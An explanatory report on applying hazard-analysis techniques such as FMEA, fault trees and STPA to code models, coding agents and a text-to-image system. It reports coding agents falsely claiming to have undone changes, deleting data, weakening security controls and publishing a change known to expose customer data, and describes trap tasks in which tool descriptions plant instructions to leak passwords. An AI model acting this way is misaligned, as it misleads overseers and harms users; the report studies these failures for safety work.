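# FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and bow-tie diagrams applied to language models and AI agents

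## The techniques and the kinds of AI system they were applied to

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm and change the design before it does. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and chemical companies have practised it for more than half a century with a small set of structured techniques. The best known are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the fault tree and the bow-tie diagram. Since 2022, researchers and AI developers have tried these techniques on programs that write code, hold conversations or carry out computer tasks on their own.

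All of this work depends on a distinction between hazards and losses. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable, such as injury, theft or loss of control over infrastructure. For example, a tank under more pressure than its walls can safely bear is a hazard, and a burst that injures a worker is a loss. The loss may never happen, because the walls may hold or the worker may be elsewhere. Designers can't control where the worker is, so they try to control the pressure.

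Testing requires a working product, or at least a prototype, and a tester who has already thought of the situation to be tested. A hazard analysis needs only a description of the design, and it helps people think of such situations. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a manual that replaced an edition of January 1966, sets the goal of finding and controlling hazards as early in a system's life as possible, when changes cost less. Testing is also impractical for rare accidents. Boeing calculated that a direct simulation needs about ten million trials to estimate a probability of 0.00001 with reasonable confidence. An analyst can instead estimate the probability of a rare event, such as a steering failure at take-off, from the frequencies of more common ones, such as valve jams, which a maintenance department can count.

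FMEA is inductive and the fault tree is deductive. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, calls a technique inductive when the analyst assumes a fault in a component and works out its effect on the whole system, and deductive when the analyst assumes the whole system has failed and works out how that could have happened.

### FMEA

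FMEA is the oldest of the four. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates it to 1949 but notes that the literature disagrees about both the year and the inventor. Some authors credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. By August 1966 the Apollo programme had a written procedure, NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), for finding the hardware items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. The US Department of Defense later replaced two standards from the 1970s with one, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). "Criticality" in these titles refers to ranking failures by how much they matter.

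In FMEA, the team lists each part of a product, or each step of a process, and records how it can fail, the cause of each failure and its effect on the whole. *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) uses the Takata airbag recall as an example. The part is the inflator, a metal device that produces gas to fill the bag. The failure mode is that it explodes, the cause is a chemical that reacts explosively after long exposure to heat, and the effect is metal shards flying at the passenger. The designers had not predicted this failure. The manufacturers recalled 67 million airbags, and 26 deaths were reported.

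An FMEA produces a worksheet with a row for each failure mode. Many teams also score every row for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, on scales they define themselves, and multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. They then work down the list from the highest number, which, as Renu points out, can leave a severe but rare failure near the bottom.

Vesely and colleagues work through an example with two amplifiers in parallel, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Adding the two probabilities, which assumes that any failure brings down the system, gives 2 in 1,000. The worksheet gives a better estimate because it separates the ways of failing.

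| Amplifier | Failure mode | Share of its failures | Effect on the system | Contribution to system failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | 90% | None: B carries on | 0 |
| A | Short | 5% | System fails | 0.00005 |
| A | Other (28 modes) | 5% | Counted as system failure | 0.00005 |
| B | Open | 90% | None: A carries on | 0 |
| B | Short | 5% | System fails | 0.00005 |
| B | Other (28 modes) | 5% | Counted as system failure | 0.00005 |

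The total is 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the crude estimate. The 28 "other" modes, such as a weak signal or an intermittent ground, count as system failures out of caution, because nobody has examined their effects.

The worksheet covers failures one at a time, so its main weakness is that it can miss failures that happen together. For example, if the two amplifiers failed independently, the probability of both failing open together would be under one in a million, which hardly matters, but it could be far higher if both sat in one overheated cabinet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. Vesely and colleagues also warn that filling in the form can take the place of thinking about the system.

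### HAZOP

According to Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, engineers in the process industries developed HAZOP in the 1970s. The international standard IEC 61882 has described it since 2001. HAZOP starts from what the designers meant to happen and looks for departures from it, whereas FMEA starts from broken parts.

In a HAZOP, a team goes through the design section by section, often one pipe or vessel at a time, and names the properties that matter there, such as temperature, pressure and flow. It then combines each property with a fixed list of guide words. Guiochet's version has eleven: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "More" applied to temperature means that the temperature is too high. "Reverse" applied to flow means that product runs backwards through the pipe, which the team might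 not think of when looking at a drawing that shows only the intended direction. For each deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, which safeguards exist and what further action is needed. It records the answers in a table much like an FMEA worksheet. A HAZOP can reveal accidents in which no part fails. For example, flow can reverse in an undamaged pipe because the pressure at the far end has risen.

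Guiochet adapted the technique to a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. In place of temperatures and flows, he used conditions that must hold during a task, such as the robot being in front of the patient. Combining that condition with the guide word "no" gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and falls. Standing up, one of the robot's fifteen uses, has nine such conditions, and six guide words apply to each, which makes 54 deviations to consider. He acknowledges that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field. The outcome depends heavily on the people taking part in the analysis.

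### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree traces one unwanted top event back through AND and OR gates to its basic causes. According to Boeing, the technique originated at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962 and was first used successfully on the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing's engineers then adapted it to aircraft. NASA was slow to adopt it. According to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, so NASA stopped relying on such calculations and used FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

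In Boeing's six-step procedure, analysts define the undesired event, learn how the system works, build the fault tree, collect failure data, calculate the probability of the top event and study the results for weak points. In the tree, they put a lower event under an OR gate if it would by itself cause the event above it. Otherwise, they work out which events are jointly necessary and sufficient to cause the event above and put those under an AND gate.

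Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, give a small example from an oil and gas pipeline. The top event is that the medium in the pipe becomes corrosive. This requires water AND an acid medium, and the acid medium requires hydrogen sulphide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide. The tree therefore has three minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic causes that bring about the top event. Each consists of water and one of the gases, so keeping the pipe dry prevents the top event whichever gases are present. This conclusion follows from the structure of the tree, without any numbers.

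With numbers the tree gives a probability. For independent events the formulas, which González-Pérez, Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective method to support Unmanned Aircraft Systems operators*, set out in an equivalent form for drone flights, are:

- AND gate: P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each gas is present with probability 0.1 and water with probability 0.2. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the AND gate gives 0.2 × 0.271 = 0.054.

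Boeing's worked example shows how engineers use such a result. The top event is the loss of nose-wheel or other landing-gear steering on an imaginary aircraft during take-off, and the first calculation put its rate at 0.012 per 100,000 flight hours. The paths that contributed most involved loose parts that could block the rudder-pedal linkage and valves that could jam. The analysts then assumed a protective cover for the linkage, a mechanism to stop one jammed valve from locking the entire steering system, and a few sturdier components. With these changes, the calculated rate fell to 0.0043.

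Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forward in time from a single initiating event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor. The path splits in two at each safety function, depending on whether it works. For example, the emergency pump may or may not start, and if it does, the water may or may not reach the core. Every path ends in an outcome, from a harmless shutdown to a release of radiation. The technique became widely known through the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two kinds of tree fit together. The event tree lays out the sequence, and a fault tree for each safety function supplies the probability that it fails when needed.

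### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram gets its shape from a fault tree on the left of an unwanted event and an event tree on the right. Its origin is poorly documented, but most accounts place it in the chemical industry of the late 1970s and credit Shell with spreading it in the 1990s.

The event in the centre of a bow-tie diagram is usually the moment when people lose control of something dangerous, before anyone has come to harm. For a fuel depot, it might be a storage tank overflowing. The causes are on the left, such as a stuck level gauge or an operator opening the wrong inlet valve, and the consequences are on the right, such as a fire or a polluted river. The bow-tie differs from a pair of trees in its attention to barriers, the controls that stop a cause from producing the event or limit the consequences afterwards. In this example, an independent high-level alarm is a barrier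 on the left-hand paths, and a wall around the tank to hold spilt fuel is a barrier on the right.

González-Pérez and colleagues add the idea of an escalation factor, which is a reason a barrier might fail, such as someone switching off an alarm for maintenance. An escalation factor can have its own barriers, such as a rule that nobody fills a tank while its alarm is off. An accurate diagram makes it easy to see which paths have three barriers and which have one, but it shows little about whether the barriers work well or whether two of them share a power cable.

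### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued that many modern accidents happen while every part is working as specified. The technique treats a system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, that send commands and receive feedback. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, and check each command for unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for the wrong duration. Finally, the analysts explain how each unsafe control action could occur. In the fuel depot, a pump controller might overfill a tank because its latest level reading is ten minutes old, even though the pump and gauge both work. An FMEA that covers only the ways the pump and gauge can break would miss this.

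### What the techniques take for granted

Vesely and colleagues define a system as a "deterministic entity" made up of discrete, interacting elements, where "deterministic" means little more than identifiable. They contrast household plumbing with Dante's Inferno, which is divided into levels but does not lend itself to analysis in the same way. Their definition contains the first assumption of the classical techniques, that an analyst can divide the design into parts and say where each one ends.

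The handbook also requires that a system have a purpose. HAZOP depends on this most, because its guide words "more" and "less" mean nothing without an intended amount. The third assumption is that people can recognise a failure. For example, two engineers with a meter will agree on whether an amplifier passes the signal. The fourth is that there are records of how similar parts have performed. The 90% in the amplifier worksheet came from prior experience with that type of amplifier, and Boeing held that only such numbers turn a "gamble" into a "calculated risk". The techniques do not depend equally on all four assumptions. A fault tree without failure rates still yields its cut sets, and a bow-tie does not need probabilities.

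Two cautions in the handbook apply to any system that changes or has unclear boundaries. The first is that an analysis no longer covers a system once it has changed, whether engineers have modified the design or a four-engine aircraft has lost an engine. The second is that an event left outside the system's boundary can dominate the risk. If each known failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, duplicating everything lowers the calculated figure to one in a million. But if the analysts left out an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than they calculated. Vesely and colleagues distrust results like 10⁻¹⁶ and write that such a system will fail "in a way not considered".

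Software had strained these assumptions before language models arrived. Guiochet notes that complex, non-deterministic decision software limits the use of quantitative techniques on robots, and that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, advises against fault correction by artificial intelligence at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed established techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They set aside techniques devised for hardware reliability, though they allowed that these might become more relevant later, and kept the bow-tie and STPA because both concentrate on controls. That choice is sensible for their subject, catastrophes that kill millions of people, but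 it is a weaker guide for more modest products that consist largely of ordinary software.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A second, much simpler program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities come from billions of numbers that the developers adjusted automatically until the model predicted a huge body of writing well. Further training then shapes it to follow instructions. Nobody wrote the rules it uses to reach an answer. Touzet and colleagues describe these models as "grown" by developers without a complete blueprint of their internal logic, unlike machines whose design dictates their function.

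A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because it normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.97 and "yes" 0.03 as the first word of a reply, about three in a hundred people who send the identical message will get a reply that starts with "yes" and continues from there. The operator can make the model always take the most likely token, but outputs may still vary. Computers that serve many users at once may add up the same numbers in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can change the result of a close choice. Operators also often add text that the user never sees, such as today's date, and the supplier may have replaced the model since last week. For an analyst, a single good answer in a test is therefore weak evidence, and a bad one may be hard to reproduce.

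The AI systems in the following cases combine such a model, or something close to it, with varying amounts of other software. A code-generation model is trained on large amounts of program code and continues a program or writes one from a description. Its code does nothing until someone runs it. A text-to-image system turns a written description into a picture. A chatbot is a language model with standing instructions from its operator, a record of the conversation so far and, usually, filters that block certain requests or replies.

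An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). At each step, the model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software reads that text, operates the tool and adds the result to what the model sees before it writes the next step. An agent's command to a database or a bank is therefore generated text, with the same randomness as the model's other output. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each of twenty steps independently had a 99% chance of going right, the whole task would go right only about 82% of the time.

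### The refund agent

This report uses one invented example throughout to show how the techniques apply to an AI system. The example is a refund agent for an online shop that sells household goods. The agent reads customers' messages, the order records it looks up (including any free-text notes from customers or couriers), and the shop's refund policy, which is part of its standing instructions. It has three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund and one hands the conversation to a human employee. It may refund up to 100 dollars per order on its own and must hand over anything larger. This limit appears only in the written instructions, and the refund tool pays whatever amount the model enters.

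When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, finds that the courier delivered a 40-dollar lamp three days ago, refunds 40 dollars and tells the customer. If the customer instead says that a manager has already approved 400 dollars for the trouble, whether the shop pays depends on how the model continues the text. The same is true of whether the agent follows a courier's note that reads like an instruction, because the model receives instructions and information in one stream of text and has no sure way to tell them apart.

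The shop's losses are paying money to people who have no claim to it, showing one customer's details to another, and denying honest customers refunds that the policy promises. A hazard is any state that can lead to one of these losses, such as the agent being about to pay a refund on an order that nobody has checked.

The refund agent only partly meets the four assumptions. The order database and the refund tool are conventional components with boundaries, and anyone would recognise a $400 payment against a $100 limit as a failure. The model itself does not divide into such components. An accurate reply that misleads a customer about her rights may not look like a failure to anybody, and the shop has no record of how often this happens. The frequency would depend on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in real use, which shifts whenever customers discover a phrase that works.

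These techniques only partly fit language models and AI agents. How much of each one still works has to be judged from evidence, and there are now enough attempts to examine. For each attempt, the questions are what the analysis found and where it stopped working.

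## OpenAI's hazard analysis of the Codex code model

OpenAI built Codex by further training one of its GPT language models on public code from GitHub. Other software could call Codex through an API, and GitHub's Copilot assistant used it to suggest code while programmers typed. Codex only produced text, and a programmer decided whether to run it.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex. The analysis started from system hazard analysis, a technique from safety-critical engineering that produces a worksheet much like an FMEA's. The worksheet's rows list hazards instead of parts, which suited Codex because nobody could divide the model into parts.

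### Testing the model before listing its hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues evaluated Codex's capabilities before analysing its hazards, an order they concede may seem counter-intuitive. They point out that ordinary risk assessments depend on unstated knowledge of what a system does and how it usually fails. An engineer analysing a pump has that knowledge, but nobody had it for Codex. A list of hazards written without it could have included hazards the model couldn't cause and omitted ones it could.

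Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how difficult a request Codex could satisfy. Existing measures didn't help much because they describe the code a model produces. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a program, and algorithmic complexity describes how the running time grows with the input. The researchers therefore graded the requests in two ways.

OpenAI's researchers classified coding requests by their level of abstraction and by the kind of reasoning the program needs. A high-level requirement states an intention, such as keeping customers from seeing each other's orders. A lower-level one includes design decisions, such as which function compares the customer's number with the number on the order. To describe the reasoning, they took attributes from formal specification, the practice of stating a program's behaviour in mathematical logic, and applied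 them to requests in plain English.

| What the request called for | Example | What Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| Relating several variables | Working out an output from several inputs | Encouraging results with two or three variables, trouble with four or more |
| Reasoning about states over time | Never dividing by zero, or knowing when to leave a loop | Did well on short, narrow requests and failed on complex, unusual ones |
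| Concurrency | Several processes sharing data safely | No correct solution that needed fairness, atomicity or synchronisation |
| Non-determinism | Random numbers, machine-learning code | Did well on small tasks and wrote useful standard code for larger ones |
| Design across several modules | Requirements for an aircraft | Worked best within one function or module and struggled beyond it |
| Control of information flow | Secret inputs that must not affect what ordinary users see | Lacked the building blocks for it |

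Ordinary requests can reach the limit on variables. A delivery charge that depends on weight, distance, membership and date relates four variables. Codex had this trouble even when the request was short and fairly concrete.

Concurrency errors are harder to notice. Suppose two processes each read a shop's balance of 100 dollars, pay out 60, and write back 40. The shop has paid out 120 dollars, but its recorded balance has fallen by only 60. A correct program makes one process wait for the other. Codex never managed this kind of coordination in the tests.

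Codex also did better on common requests, and could often solve a well-known exercise but then fail on an unfamiliar problem that looked no harder. A single word in the prompt often determined whether the code was correct. Function names, existing comments and prompt length also affected the results, and Codex sometimes called functions that didn't exist. For these reasons, Khlaaf and colleagues say nobody could be certain whether it met their criteria.

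The paper describes these results in words, without pass rates, and lists as a limitation that a human expert had to interpret and classify the outputs. Another expert using other prompts might have set the limit at three variables or at five. The evaluation still established that Codex couldn't design a large system, which was the fact the risk scores depended on most.

### Four losses and a grid of scores

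Khlaaf and colleagues judged that the standard severity scales didn't cover the harms that a language model could cause, so they defined four losses of their own:

- Direct harm, which includes physical, emotional and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and the denial of important services.
- Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation, where the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others, or joining extremists.
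- Discriminatory harm, where the output helps to perpetuate systemic harm against a group.
- Consequential error, where the output leads people or institutions into misjudgements that make lives worse. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

They then scored each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The probability levels came from a US Department of Defense safety standard. A grid called the Hazard Risk Index maps each pair of scores to a decision.

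| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
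| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means senior management decides whether to accept the risk. Unlike a risk priority number, the index doesn't include a detection score or multiply scores, and a catastrophic hazard always goes to management, however rare it is.

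The severity scale is loosely worded in places. It lists "direct harm" as catastrophic, alongside death, but direct harm includes the suffering that an abusive reply causes. Read literally, the scale gives an insult and a fatal accident the same score. It also doesn't cover money, so the owner of the refund agent would have to add a line for fraudulent refunds before using it.

The team also considered distribution, meaning whether a harm falls mostly on one group of people. Without it, a hazard that does a little damage to everyone could get the same score as one that does the same total damage to a small minority. But distribution has no scale and isn't part of the grid. It appears as a comment beside a score, and the paper gives no rule for how much it should count.

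### Three rows of the worksheet

Khlaaf and colleagues published three simplified rows as an illustration.

| | Building dangerous systems | Biased code | Bugs that breed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | State actors or others gain the ability to build safety-critical systems | Suggestions encode bias that harms or benefits groups unequally | Code with a bug in it prompts Codex to write more buggy code |
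| Trigger | Someone describes a weapons or aerospace system and Codex writes part of it | A programmer asks for code that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive trait | A programmer uses Copilot to improve a project and enters a prompt with a bug |
| Effect | Malicious groups build lethal systems more easily | An application assumes that there are two genders and misgenders people | The project becomes vulnerable and exposes its users |
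| First score | 1E | 2B | 2B |
| Controls | Limits on the number of requests and on the writing of helper functions | Usage policies, blocked suggestions, documentation, better training data | Code-scanning tools, targeted training, documentation |
| Score with controls | 3E | 2C | 2C |
| Check on the controls | Repeated evaluation of capabilities | Repeated evaluation, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) | Red teaming and human evaluation |

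The first column shows why the capability evaluation mattered so much. The harm it covers is as severe as any in the paper but gets the lowest probability, because Codex could only handle tightly specified, narrow problems. The change from 1E to 3E with controls is harder to understand. A limit on requests might make it less likely that someone builds a weapon with Codex, but it doesn't make the weapon less deadly. The probability was already at the bottom of the scale, so only the severity score could improve. The grid gives 1E and 3E the same decision, so the change had no practical effect.

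In the other two columns, the outcome depends on the controls. The company would have to stop at 2B, but its managers may accept the risk at 2C. Khlaaf and colleagues write that it is still an open question how far each control lowers the index, so the step that would let a company release the product had the least evidence behind it.

### Priority risks and proposed controls

Khlaaf and colleagues also listed priority risks other than faulty code. They thought Codex could make disinformation, surveillance and deepfakes cheaper by speeding up the development of machine-learning models. Codex might suggest code that looked right but didn't do what the programmer had asked for, which would hurt beginners most. Experienced programmers might trust the tool too much and stop checking its output, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". The list also covered unclear liability for copied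 code, US export controls, lost jobs and the models' energy use.

OpenAI could adopt some of the proposed controls immediately, such as limiting the number of requests, filtering outputs, documenting the model's limits, scanning suggestions for known flaws, highlighting generated code or adding short delays so that programmers would read it. To reduce biased completions, Khlaaf and colleagues suggested that the tool wait for clearer evidence of what the user meant. For example, it shouldn't always complete "f" as "female", but it could reasonably do so after "fem". Longer-term measures included training on small, carefully chosen sets of examples, removing libraries useful for surveillance or deepfakes from the training data, and studying the effects on employment.

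They didn't rank these controls, because the best choice depends on the product and its costs. They recommended making the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, which leaves a company to weigh the safety benefit against the cost. Many of the controls also rely on a person reading the code before it has any effect, which was a reasonable assumption for Copilot in 2022.

### How much evidence the scores had

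The severity scores were expert judgement, and the evidence for the probability scores was uneven. The team had its own tests to support the weapons score. For vulnerable code, it cited a concurrent study in which Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined Copilot's suggestions with the code scanner CodeQL. It gave no measurement to support the B for biased code. Khlaaf and colleagues say that the novelty of the technology often ruled out quantitative analysis, so they used the standard's qualitative labels. They advise that specialists in safety, policy, security, engineering and law do the scoring together, but they don't report how far separate scorers agreed.

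Better tests of the model would solve only part of this problem, because a probability in the grid also depends on the operational profile. Suppose the shop sends the refund agent 200 test messages that falsely claim a manager's approval, and the agent pays in three cases. If 50 customers a month try this trick, the shop can expect fewer than one bad payment a month. If the trick spreads on social media and 2,000 customers a month try it, the shop can expect 30. The hazard might then move from "remote" to "frequent" even though the agent hasn't changed.

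*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) keeps the Hazard Risk Index but describes the probability of failure in AI-based systems as an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. It proposes assessing risk only within defined operating conditions and adding worksheet columns for the application, the users and the assets at stake. This makes a score easier to interpret, but assessors still have to estimate the probability of failure.

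### From suggestions to actions

The 1E in the weapons row is out of date. It was based on Codex being unable to write more than small pieces of code, and developers now give coding agents whole projects. (OpenAI has also reused the name Codex for one of these agents.) *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, most of them in private production code, including a project of roughly 250,000 lines. The requests were deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster". Codex failed at high-level requests like these, but in November 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts. To pass, an agent had to meet every essential criterion, which often included an honest report of what it had and hadn't checked. Most of the 19 models passed fewer than one attempt in five.

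Khlaaf and colleagues expected this risk to grow as models improved. They called the weapons risk low for the "current implementation" and asked for repeated evaluation. If a new evaluation raised the probability by one letter, to 1D, senior management would have to make the decision, and at 1C the company would have to stop. The proposed limit on helper functions is also obsolete, because customers expect a coding agent to write them.

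A larger change is that agents carry out their own commands. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked the agent Claude Code to set up a database on Microsoft's Azure cloud service for 35 megabytes of data. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400. Highlighted code and short delays would not have helped, because there was no suggestion to read.

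### Hazard categories from issue reports

In 2022 the analysts had to imagine most of their hazards. Users of coding agents now report failures publicly on GitHub. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 of these reports about 13 systems, used three language models to narrow them to 789, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They sorted the failures into 33 types, and one report could belong to several. In trial rounds of 30 and 39 reports, two additional annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author's labels. The 2022 scores had no such check.

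*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a shorter list of nine classes, drawn from reports about Codex (the agent) and Claude Code and from the safety policy for Claude Code's automatic mode. It defines each class by an effect that a program can check, and it lists what the class excludes. For example, downloading untrusted code doesn't count as running it, and deleting temporary files the agent made during the task doesn't count as destruction.

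| Hazard in the 2022 analysis | Incidents among the 547 of Al Hasan and Biswas | Nearest class of Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | Insecure practices: 41 | Risk code generation, unsafe code delivery |
| Plausible but wrong output, and too much trust in it | Deception: 86; false assurance: 50 | Deceptive output |
| Output that departs from the user's intention | Violated constraints or instructions: 221 | No class of its own |
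| Biased code | Offensive or biased code: 10 | None |
| Copied intellectual property | Copyright violation: 1 | None |
| Lost jobs, inequality, environmental damage | None | None |
| No entry | Destructive operations: 134 | Destructive operations |
| No entry | Bypassed authorisation: 100 | Security control weakening |

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" to mean that an agent reported doing something it hadn't done, and they make no claim about intent. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave the existing code alone. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

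The largest group, violated constraints, matters for the refund agent because its 100-dollar limit is a written instruction, like the developer's. These reports are a good reason for the shop to build the limit into the refund tool, so that any larger refund fails whatever the model writes.

The product mostly explains the missing entries in the 2022 list. Codex couldn't delete a database or work outside its permitted folder, because it had no access to databases or folders. The other two columns have empty cells because people complain on GitHub about what happened to their own projects. A customer whom an application misgenders doesn't know which tool wrote it, and a programmer who has lost a job doesn't file a bug report. Al Hasan and Biswas also excluded deliberate misuse, so their data couldn't have contained the weapons hazard. A company that replaced the 2022 list with categories from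 issue reports would lose the harms to people who don't use its product, so it would do better to keep both.

Issue reports also improve the grid's severity score but not its probability score. They are good evidence of severity because the damage has already happened, and Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical. Over 65% of the incidents arose during bug fixing and during setup or configuration, but nobody knows how many such tasks went well, so the reports don't show how likely a failure is. Al Hasan and Biswas warn against reading their figures as failure rates and add that public trackers favour severe, visible failures in popular tools.

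Feng and colleagues did measure rates in an artificial setting. They wrote 212 tasks with a trap in each, such as a tool description that tells the agent to send passwords along with a routine query. A program then searched the tool's records for planted fake passwords. Each task had a harmless twin that needed the same skills, because an agent that avoids a trap may be too weak to reach it. The weapons score for Codex had the same ambiguity, since the model was safe in that area only because it was not capable enough.

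Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless twins in all four attempts. It caused harm in at least one of four attempts on 20.9% of the matching tasks with traps, so its average harm rate for a single attempt was between about 5% and 21%. The agents ran without their usual permission checks, and every task used to measure harm contained a trap, so these harm rates can't be entered directly in the probability column either. They would have to be combined with an estimate of how often real projects contain such traps.

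The same experiments show that a hazard worksheet has to score a model together with the program that runs it. GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both a minimal agent program, Mini-SWE-agent, and OpenAI's Codex program, but its harm rate on the tasks with traps was 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in the Codex program. Feng and colleagues attribute some failures in the Codex program to its standing instructions, which tell the model to keep going until the task is finished. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data, considered pausing, cited those instructions and published the change. Other researchers have gone further and analysed a coding agent as one part of the company that uses it.

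## FMEA and STPA compared on a text-to-image system

Khlaaf and colleagues adapted a standard worksheet for Codex. A year later, in *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA, both unaltered, to a text-to-image system used by professional artists. They wanted to know whether techniques designed to prevent physical accidents would also reveal social harms, such as a filter that works well for one group of people and badly for another.

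### Six analyses of one product

Rismani and colleagues had to learn about the system before analysing it, whereas engineers who carry out a hazard analysis usually know the system from working on it. They ran three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, who described how they used image generators and what had gone wrong. They also interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed such systems, for an hour each, and read public documents, including a description of how Google filtered the training data for its Parti model.

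They then chose three parts of the product's development and use, which they called scopes:

- Data preparation: engineers filter a large collection of pictures and captions to make a training set.
- Integration: engineers combine the image model with two classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. One checks the user's prompt for adult content, and the other checks the finished picture.
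- Use: a filmmaker generates pictures for a storyboard to show a client.

The lead author carried out an FMEA and an STPA on each scope, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, on top of the workshops and interviews.

For the FMEAs, the lead author considered whether each step or component might not work at all, work only partly, do too much, get worse over time or do something unintended. These prompts work much like HAZOP guide words. For the STPAs, the lead author started with six losses based on what the artists and developers valued (creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation), then followed the usual STPA steps.

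| Scope | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 22 failure modes in six filtering steps | 22 unsafe control actions in four commands |
| Integration | 14 failure modes in three components | 16 unsafe control actions in six commands |
| Use | 11 failure modes in three steps | 9 unsafe control actions in three commands |

FMEA and STPA each produced 47 entries in total. The tie means little because the team describes most of these lists as incomplete, so the counts partly reflect where the analyst stopped.

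### What the techniques found

Both techniques found the obvious problems with filters. A filter that is too loose lets adult or private material into the training data, and the model may later produce sexual images of real people without their consent, while one that is too strict leaves too little data to train a good model.

Both also found that a filter meant to remove text in other languages may remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. A model that never saw those words in training can't draw what they describe, so it is less useful to artists from the groups that coined them. Rismani and colleagues hadn't seen anyone discuss this failure before.

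Only the STPA found problems between teams. In the data scope, the company's responsible-AI team tells the product team what to filter. If it does this too late, the product team has to proceed without the right filters, and the data can be poor, harmful or unrepresentative. In the integration scope, the product team adjusts the image model but never sees the classifiers' results, so it may not learn that it has constrained the model badly. In the use scope, the client may state the requirements late, or the filmmaker may give up after a few disappointing pictures.

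Rismani and colleagues don't list the failures that only the FMEA found, but their worksheets suggest some candidates, such as the system taking a long time to produce a picture, or the prompt filter working for English but missing Arabic typed in Latin letters. Neither appears among the published unsafe control actions, but the comparison is incomplete because the paper's appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions as the full list for both data preparation and integration. The FMEA also ranked its entries. For example, a filter that catches only some sensitive data scored 315 and a missing filter scored 80, partly because the team would notice a missing filter sooner.

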